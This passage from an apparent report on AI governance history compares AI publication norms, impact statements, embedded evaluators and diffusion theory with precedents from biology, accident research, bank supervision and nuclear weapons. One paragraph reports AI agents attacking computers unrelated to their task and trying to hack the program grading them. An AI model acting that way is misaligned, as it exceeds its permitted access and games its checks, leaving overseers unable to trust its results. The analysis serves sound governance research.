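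Biologists already had experience with publishing dangerous results. In 2001 Australian scientists reported that adding a gene to the mousepox virus let it kill even some vaccinated mice. In 2004 a committee of the US National Academies listed seven kinds of experiment that deserved review before anyone carried them out or published the results. In December 2011 a biosecurity advisory board created by the US government recommended that two journals leave out important details of experiments that made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. The board reversed its advice in March 2012 after seeing revised papers, and the journals published them in May and June. Also in March, the government ordered its agencies to review the research they funded on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins.

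OpenAI borrowed the general idea behind its staged release and gave credit for it. Its announcement said that biotechnology and cybersecurity had long debated responsible publication. The relevant reading was also easy to find, since seven months before the announcement Zwetsloot's syllabus had listed a chapter on scientists' control of dual-use research and a book on governing dual-use technologies. Brundage, who had recommended learning from both biotechnology and cybersecurity, was by then working at OpenAI.

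OpenAI borrowed biologists' concern about publication but few of the institutions they had built around it. It chose its own criteria, judged its own model and made its publication decision after training was complete. In biology, the 2004 committee had wanted institutions to review certain experiments in advance, and the biosecurity board was separate from the scientists whose papers it judged. An outside reviewer might also have answered critics who suspected OpenAI of seeking publicity.

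But the biologists' system was far from finished. The board saw the bird flu papers only after the scientists had done the experiments, and its change of mind angered some members. Staged release also let OpenAI publish a weaker version first, watch what people did with it and then decide about the next one, which a journal cannot do with research on a dangerous virus.

In August 2019 two recent Brown University graduates trained and published their own copy of OpenAI's full GPT-2 model, using about $50,000 worth of computing. Anyone could then obtain a model of that size, although OpenAI withheld its own until November. Biosecurity boards face the same difficulty when a second laboratory can repeat an experiment, but copying a virus usually requires specialised skills and a laboratory.

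### Broader impact statements

In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, began requiring authors to include a statement on the ethical aspects and future social consequences of their work, both good and bad. Three older programmes had tried to make scientists consider these issues.

| Programme | When it applies | Who considers the effects |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics review boards, which US law has required for many studies of people since the 1970s | Before a study begins | A board separate from the research team |
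| The ethics programme of the US Human Genome Project, from 1990 | Alongside the research | Specialists with their own grants, from 3 to 5 per cent of the budget |
| The US National Science Foundation's "broader impacts" criterion, from 1997 | Before funding | Applicants, whose answers reviewers assess |
| NeurIPS statements, from 2020 | After the research, when authors submit a paper | The authors |

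Ethics review boards are the best known of these, but the NeurIPS requirement asked authors about the long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained from their research, which US federal rules say a board should not consider. Much AI research also involves no human subjects, so no board reviews it.

The National Science Foundation's criterion is a closer match, and NeurIPS could have learned from its history. Many scientists found the criterion vague and treated it as a formality, and in 2002 the foundation began returning proposals that did not address it. NeurIPS authors also had little guidance, and many objected that they could not foresee the uses of abstract work. In 2021 the organisers replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist that included a question about negative social effects.

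The instructions to NeurIPS authors credited none of these programmes, but calls for papers aren't expected to include references. The organisers were machine learning researchers, and similar proposals had circulated in computer science since at least 2018, when Brent Hecht and colleagues urged peer reviewers to require authors to discuss harmful effects. AI governance researchers made the historical comparison afterwards, in 2021, when Carina Prunkl, Dafoe and colleagues examined the requirement alongside ethics review boards and funders' impact criteria. They warned about the lack of established good practice and recommended better guidance and more openness. The requirement is the closest of the three candidates to reinvention, but the people who introduced it were mostly outside AI governance.

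The most serious loss was in timing, because authors write the statement after finishing their experiments, when the main thing they can still change is what to publish. In Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten's terms for responsible innovation, the statement encourages anticipation but leaves little room for responsiveness. Earlier involvement does not guarantee influence, though. Critics of the genome project's ethics programme complained that its specialists had money to study the science but no power to alter it.

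In 2020 Stanford University began requiring applicants for certain AI grants to describe the risks their projects posed to society and what they would do about them. A panel from several disciplines reviewed the answers before the university released the money. The review therefore had some power over researchers and came early enough to change a project's design, which a statement written after the experiments could not do. Michael Bernstein and colleagues, who ran the scheme, reported that it reviewed 41 proposals in its first year and that 58 per cent of the researchers who answered a survey thought it had influenced their project's design. That figure may be too favourable, because it rests on the impressions of researchers whose funding the scheme controlled.

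## Research that early AI governance overlooked

Research on accidents, regulation, the skills of weapons designers, and the spread of technologies through economies would have helped Dafoe with his 2018 agenda. AI governance writers took up some of this research quite early and some of it hardly at all.

### How small faults combine

Maas took the idea of normal accidents from Charles Perrow, who argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. Two properties make a system prone to such accidents. In an interactively complex system, parts affect one another in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot see. In a tightly coupled system, each step follows the last too quickly for anyone to work out what is wrong. A nuclear power station has both properties. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, while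 a university is complex but loosely coupled, so staff have time to correct a mistake in the timetable.

Perrow's main example was the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, workers were clearing a blocked filter when the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. The turbine shut down, and seconds later so did the reactor. Backup pumps started, but no water got through, because a maintenance crew had left two valves closed. Pressure rose until a relief valve opened. It should have closed within seconds, but it stuck open, and cooling water began to escape.

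The relief valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel went out when the controls signalled it to close, and the operators took this to mean that it had closed. Steam was pushing up the water level in the tank where they measured it, so the reactor looked too full. They had learned in training to fear overfilling, so they cut back the emergency cooling. More than two hours passed before somebody shut another valve behind the stuck one. About half the core melted, though little radiation reached the surrounding area.

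None of these faults would have been serious alone, but faults can combine in many ways. A system with 10 parts has 210 possible sets of four faults, while one with 100 parts has about 3.9 million, and nobody can train for them all. Extra safety devices may not help, because they are also parts that can fail. In 1966, a metal plate that engineers had added to the Fermi reactor near Detroit for safety came loose and blocked the coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

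Perrow also thought that no organisation could manage complexity and tight coupling at once, because complexity requires operators who are free to improvise and tight coupling requires strict procedures that everyone follows immediately. He concluded that people should give up nuclear power and nuclear weapons.

### High reliability and system safety

At Berkeley in the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin studied organisations that seemed to contradict Perrow, including air traffic control and the flight decks of aircraft carriers. Carrier crews land jets on a moving deck at night with few accidents. The researchers found that authority shifted with the situation. Officers gave the orders in quiet periods, but during landings even a junior sailor who saw a hazard could stop a landing. Crews trained constantly and rewarded people for admitting mistakes. When a sailor on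 one carrier reported losing a tool on the deck, commanders diverted airborne planes to bases on land until the crew found it, and praised the sailor at a ceremony the next day.

The Berkeley group chose organisations for their good records, so their studies cannot show how many others followed the same practices and had accidents anyway. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on American nuclear weapons, whose custodians also had a good record, and found far more near misses than the high-reliability researchers would have expected. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, a guard in Minnesota mistook a bear climbing a fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring triggered the signal to launch instead. Pilots ran to fighters armed with nuclear weapons, and an officer drove onto the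 runway to stop them.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, objected that both theories confuse safety with reliability. A system can be unsafe even if every part works as designed. NASA's Mars Polar Lander probably crashed in 1999 because its software registered the jolt of its legs unfolding as a touchdown and shut off the engines while the craft was still in the air. The legs and the software both met their specifications. Leveson therefore treats safety as a problem of control. Engineers list the conditions that a system must never violate, then check that somebody or something enforces each one and gets accurate feedback. These controllers include managers and regulators as well as machines.

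At Three Mile Island, her approach would begin with the panel light, which showed the command sent to the valve rather than the valve's position. It would also cover an incident 18 months earlier at a plant in Ohio, where a similar valve stuck open and the operators also cut back the cooling. An engineer at the company that had built both reactors urged it to warn its customers, but no warning reached Three Mile Island. So the accident was more foreseeable than Perrow suggested. American power companies seem to have reached the same conclusion, since within a year they had founded an institute to share reports of such incidents and inspect one another's plants.

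### Accident research and AI

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, applied Perrow's theory to AI two years before Dafoe's agenda. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), he proposed judging a weapon by the damage it could do before a person managed to stop it. He discussed the American Patriot missile batteries that shot down a British and an American aircraft during the 2003 Iraq war. A crew that makes a mistake can stop and think, but an autonomous weapon may repeat its error until it runs out of ammunition, and every copy has the same flaw. In *Technology Roulette* (2018), Richard Danzig warned more broadly that armed forces competing for superiority would adopt systems too complex and new to control. Dafoe thanked Danzig and cited Perrow in his agenda.

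AI governance, then, did not overlook normal accidents. It is more likely to have overlooked Leveson's work and the high-reliability studies. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an influential 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, attributed AI accidents to the poor design of AI systems. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe later answered it with case studies that included the people around the system. *AI Governance Needs Sociotechnical Expertise*, by Oduro and Kneese, summarises Raji and Dobbe's findings on two crashes of autonomous vehicles. The vehicles had suitable technical safeguards, but the human operators seldom used them or hesitated to do so.

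Perrow would have distrusted an explanation that stops at operator error, because investigators blame operators very often. Someone using Leveson's method would also ask why the company expected a person to watch a car drive itself for hours and then react in a second. The crashes still support the main point that testing a vehicle's software alone would have missed the danger.

As late as 2022, Büthe, Djeffal and colleagues called the "system effects" of introducing AI an underappreciated risk. By 2023, researchers were testing whether safety engineering methods suited machine learning, and Dan Hendrycks and colleagues were citing Perrow and the high-reliability studies in their work on catastrophic risk.

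AI developers would find it hard to copy the practices of an aircraft carrier's crew. The crew repeats the same operation thousands of times with equipment that changes slowly, whereas developers replace their models every few months. Leveson's method needs less repetition, but it assumes that people can state the forbidden conditions in advance and that the controls will hold. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a group of AI agents attacked computers unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. Leveson's method would help investigators find out who had given the agents access to those computers and who was monitoring the agents. But AI agents, unlike relief valves, can look for ways around their controls, so AI safety engineers also need methods from computer security, which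 are designed for adversaries who do this.

### Persuasion backed by penalties

Leveson counted regulators among the controls on a dangerous system, and scholars of regulation study how regulators get companies to comply. Ian Ayres, an American lawyer and economist, and John Braithwaite, an Australian criminologist, gave the most influential answer in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They pictured enforcement as a pyramid, with persuasion at the wide base. If a company doesn't respond, regulators send a warning, then impose fines, then prosecute, and at the top they suspend or cancel its licence. If the company starts to comply, they move back down.

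They recommended starting with persuasion because many companies break rules through ignorance or carelessness, and early punishment turns cooperative managers into hostile ones. But persuasion works on the less cooperative only if they believe that the regulator might go to the top. Suppose a company saves $10 million by skipping a safety test, and the regulator has an even chance of finding out. A fine of $1 million costs it $500,000 on average, so it will skip the test. If a suspended licence would cost it $200 million, and the regulator suspends licences in a fraction $q$ of the cases it discovers, the company does better to run the test when

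$$0.5 \times q \times 200 > 10, \qquad \text{that is, when } q > 0.1.$$

A regulator can therefore deter the company by imposing its strongest penalty in just over a tenth of the cases it discovers, and can settle the rest by persuasion.

Regulators who spend their time persuading an industry may come to share its views. This is one form of capture, in which a regulator serves the companies it oversees. The economist George Stigler described another in 1971. A rule that keeps out competitors may be worth millions to each established company while costing each customer a few cents, so the companies lobby for it and the customers don't notice. To counter capture, Ayres and Braithwaite proposed giving public interest groups the same information as the regulator, a place in its negotiations, and the right to sue companies when the regulator failed to act.

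They also described enforced self-regulation, in which each company writes its own safety rules and the state approves them and punishes breaches. California's frontier AI law is similar. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but officials do not approve the framework first.

Legal scholars were already writing about how to regulate AI in the field's early years. Matthew Scherer proposed an American agency to certify AI systems in 2016, and in 2019 Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, suggested that governments license private regulators to compete for AI companies' business. But Dafoe and his colleagues wrote far more about treaties than about inspectors, so it is fair to say that their agenda overlooked research on regulation. Work on regulatory capture in AI came later still. For a study published in 2024, Kevin Wei and colleagues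 interviewed 17 experts about AI companies' influence on policy.

### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic adopted an idea from bank regulation in the autumn of 2026. In his September essay, Amodei proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. He cited as a precedent the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic committed to giving this access and called on governments to require it of other companies.

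On 15 October, Anthropic announced the details in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company argued that it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of the information would help criminals or competitors, so outsiders should see the evidence and publish their conclusions. The first team came from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026) that Anthropic gave six METR staff office space, company computers and about the same access as its own risk team, and that the company repeated the comparison with resident bank examiners.

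| | Resident examiners at a large American bank | METR's team at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Source of authority | Law | A contract with the company |
| Access | Internal systems and staff | Internal systems and staff, except for customer data, privileged legal advice and, normally, the design of the models |
| Powers | Can order the bank to stop an activity, limit its growth, replace managers or, in extreme cases, close | Can investigate and publish |
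| Publication | Findings are mostly confidential | Anthropic cannot block a report, but can demand cuts in agreed categories and decides what falls within them |

Julie Andersen Hill, a banking law specialist who heads the University of Wyoming's law school, considers the difference in powers fundamental. She told CNBC that if AI companies choose their evaluators, control what they see and can ignore their conclusions, the result looks much like an internal compliance department, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”,专家:评估员无权叫停AI* (2026). Albert Ziegler, whose team at the security company XBOW tests unreleased models, agreed that evaluators have no veto but said they could still find risks the developer had missed and force it to make an informed decision before release.

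In Ayres and Braithwaite's terms, METR works at the base of the pyramid, with nothing above it unless a government adds penalties. Publicity is its only sanction, so cuts to its reports matter more than they would to a bank examiner, who can act on secret findings. METR's staff wrote in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that they could share their main conclusions freely but that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic explained that this evidence could have helped other developers move faster. Anthropic could cut anything from that assessment that was not already public, a broader right than it had described in October.

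Access seems to have been useful. Before the new terms took effect, METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report and saw examples of worrying behaviour that the public version left out. It concluded from these examples that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have thought. METR could also tell readers that it had relied on unpublished evidence, so they at least knew how much they were taking on trust.

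### What research on bank examiners has found

Economists have some evidence that close supervision makes banks safer. Supervisors spend more time on the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district. Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser compared these banks with similar ones that ranked lower because their districts had bigger banks. The banks that got more attention had safer loans and did not grow more slowly or earn less. However, these supervisors had legal powers, so the study cannot show whether monitoring without those powers would have had the same effect.

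Federal and state examiners take turns inspecting many American banks on a fixed schedule. Another group of economists, Sumit Agarwal and colleagues, found in 2014 that the federal examiners lowered the same banks' ratings almost twice as often as the state examiners did. An examiner's employer therefore affects the verdict, which is a reason to worry about AI evaluators whose access depends on the company's goodwill. According to Bot Mutiny's blog post *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. That removes one source of pressure, but Anthropic could still decline to renew the arrangement.

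Examiners can also miss problems at the banks where they work. About a hundred worked at JPMorgan Chase in 2012, when its London traders lost more than $6 billion. They missed the problem partly because the bank had not told them how large the trades were. At Silicon Valley Bank, supervisors found many of the problems but did not press hard enough. They relied on mild measures although stronger ones were available, and the bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed in March 2023.

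Examiners who work with the same bank for a long time may become reluctant to escalate problems. In 2009 David Beim, a finance professor, interviewed staff at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and heard that some supervisors had become too deferential to the banks they oversaw. Agencies rotate staff to prevent this, but not always consistently. Sanneh (2026), in *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'*, reports that Congress's auditors again criticised the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation for not requiring the case managers on its supervisory teams to rotate. Rotation would be harder for AI evaluators, because few people have the expertise and each new team would need time to learn how the company works.

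Legal powers are not enough either, since governments can narrow them. Law360's *FDIC's Hill Says Supervision Rule Won't Tie Examiner Hands* describes a new rule that limits what American bank examiners may criticise. The FDIC's chairman said the rule would focus their work without weakening it. The leading Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wanted regulators to scrap such limits because of the growing risks from AI, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

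Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry should police itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning the commercial race when its chief executive proposed slowing it. His suspicion fits Stigler's theory, since costly supervision burdens small competitors more than large ones. But it supports putting a public authority in charge of the evaluators more than it supports removing them. Anthropic borrowed the practice of placing examiners inside banks, but only a government can give evaluators the powers that bank examiners have.

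### Knowledge that nobody writes down

Sociologists of weapons have studied what happens to a technology when its makers stop developing it, whereas AI regulators and evaluators deal with companies that want to continue. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi disputed the common belief that nobody can uninvent the bomb. They argued that designers rely on tacit knowledge, which people acquire by practice and from one another and cannot fully write down. If all countries stopped designing and testing nuclear weapons, this knowledge would disappear as the designers retired. A later government could recover it, but might need something like a new Manhattan Project.

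MacKenzie and Spinardi drew part of their argument from the sociologist Harry Collins, who had studied British laboratories trying to copy a new kind of laser in the early 1970s. He found nobody who had succeeded from written instructions alone. Those who built a working laser had spent time with someone who already had one. The American weapons designers MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed said that even the best computer programs left a great deal to judgement. The two also pointed out that later nuclear powers took years to build a bomb, although these countries knew it was possible and had much more information than the first designers.

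The delays are weak evidence by themselves, because those countries also had to build factories for uranium or plutonium. A better example came after the article. The United States stopped making a secret warhead material, code-named Fogbank, around 1990. When officials needed more a decade later, the plant was gone and few of its workers remained. Engineers followed the old records, but the product failed. They later discovered that Fogbank depended on an impurity that the original workers had added without knowing it mattered.

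An American experiment provides contrary evidence. Between 1964 and 1967, the Livermore weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources, and experts judged that their design would probably work. But the physicists did not have to build the bomb, and tacit skill should matter most in manufacture.

The argument mostly doesn't apply to a trained AI model. Its developers needed to know how to choose data and rescue failed training runs, but the finished model is a file. Someone who downloads it can run it without learning any of those skills, just as the owner of a laser can use it without being able to build one. Once thousands of people have copies, the model could disappear only if they all deleted it or lost the computers to run it.

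Training the next model still takes skill, so MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument applies better to a long pause in development. Teams would break up and lose their skills, and restarting would take longer than reloading old programs. But open-weight models have stayed within months of the best closed ones, which suggests that know-how spreads fast. Researchers change employers and publish papers, and a developer can train a model on a stronger model's answers without knowing how the stronger one was built. If AI systems come to do most AI research, the model files may also hold some of the skill needed to build new models, and anyone who stole them would get that skill too.

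AI may also weaken the barrier that tacit knowledge poses to other weapons. Would-be makers of biological weapons have often failed because they lacked laboratory skill. In a 2025 study, OpenAI's model o3 outscored 94 per cent of expert virologists on questions about practical laboratory problems in each expert's speciality. A novice still has to learn to handle cells, but advice from a model replaces some of what an apprentice used to learn from a colleague.

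AI governance writers made little use of this research at first. Dafoe does not cite MacKenzie and Spinardi in the notes to his agenda, although Maas cited them the next year in his article on military AI. The word "overlooked" fits this research better than it fits the accident literature. The omission weakened proposals to verify AI agreements, which concentrate on chips although skilled people are another scarce input. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States, Europe, Japan and Russia set up a centre in Moscow that paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research, so that they would not sell their skills abroad. Negotiators of a pause in AI would need a similar plan for the engineers it left without work.

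### Being first or spreading widely

MacKenzie and Spinardi studied how hard it is to make a technology, while the political scientist Jeffrey Ding studies how widely people use it. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Ding argued that historians and governments pay too much attention to which country invents a technology or dominates the newest industry. In his account, a general-purpose technology changes the balance of power by raising productivity in many industries, which takes decades, and the country that spreads it best gains the most.

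Reorganising work around a new technology is the slow part of adopting it. In the 1890s, American factories drove their machines by belts from one steam engine. Owners who only replaced the engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came after owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work, which most did not do until the 1920s, some 40 years after the first power stations. Ding argues that this reorganisation depends less on brilliant scientists than on large numbers of ordinary engineers, the schools that train them, and common standards.

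| Period | The glamorous new industry | The technology that spread | Country that gained most |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1780 to 1840 | Cotton textiles | Iron machinery | Britain |
| About 1870 to 1914 | Chemicals, led by Germany | Machine tools and interchangeable parts | United States |
| About 1960 to 2000 | Consumer electronics and memory chips, led by Japan | Computers | United States |

The Japanese case is the most useful for his argument because many people at the time predicted the opposite. By the late 1980s Japanese companies made about half the world's chips, and American officials feared that Japan would overtake the United States, but it never did. American businesses adopted computers more widely, and American universities trained far more people to program them. Still, three cases is a small number, and Japan's property and banking crisis after 1990 would have held it back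 anyway.

A short calculation shows why a lead may matter less than it seems. Suppose a leading country starts using a technology $L$ years before its rival and extends it to $a$ per cent of its economy each year, while the rival manages $b$ per cent, with $b$ larger than $a$. The rival catches up after

$$t = \frac{bL}{b - a} \text{ years.}$$

Suppose the leader starts three years before its rival and extends the technology to another 1 per cent of its economy each year, while the rival extends it to another 2 per cent. The rival draws level in year six. By year 20 the rival uses the technology in 34 per cent of its economy and the leader in 20 per cent.

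This research was the least overlooked of the four, because Dafoe's group at Oxford knew the subject well. Ding worked in the group, wrote its 2018 report on China's AI strategy, and later published with Dafoe on how electricity changed warfare. A colleague there, Jade Leung, also studied general-purpose technologies in her thesis, *Who Will Govern Artificial Intelligence?*, but she focused on who controls them. She predicted from the American histories of aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography that the state would tighten its hold on AI through tools such as export controls, and that researchers would lose influence. Ding's conclusion has had less effect on policy than the idea of a race, perhaps because officials find it easier to announce a bigger data centre than to train technicians.

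The main objection to applying his theory to AI is that earlier general-purpose technologies, such as the electric motor, could not do research or design better versions of themselves. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build its successors. METR's assessment gives this some support. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Bot Mutiny reports that METR would not have been surprised by a speed-up of around 1.3 or 3 times, and that it estimated only 1.4 times when it included other developers' models.

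If a leading company doubles its speed and its rival does not, its lead grows each year by what the rival achieves in a year. In the calculation above, $L$ would then grow instead of staying at three years, and the follower might never catch up. AI could also remove the bottleneck that Ding considers decisive. A country short of engineers cannot quickly train a million more, but it might rent AI systems that do the same work. Its position would then depend on whoever supplied those systems.

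The first of these changes weakens Ding's argument less than the second. Companies do not rebuild factories, hospitals do not rewrite procedures and legislatures do not change laws twice as fast just because models improve twice as fast, so much of the economic gain could still arrive slowly. If AI systems can also do the reorganising, his historical pattern is a much weaker guide. It is also of little use for predicting sudden military advantages, because he studied shifts in economic power over several decades. A government that fears a rival's cyberattack next year has reason to care who is first, even if it would be wrong to judge its economic future by that lead.
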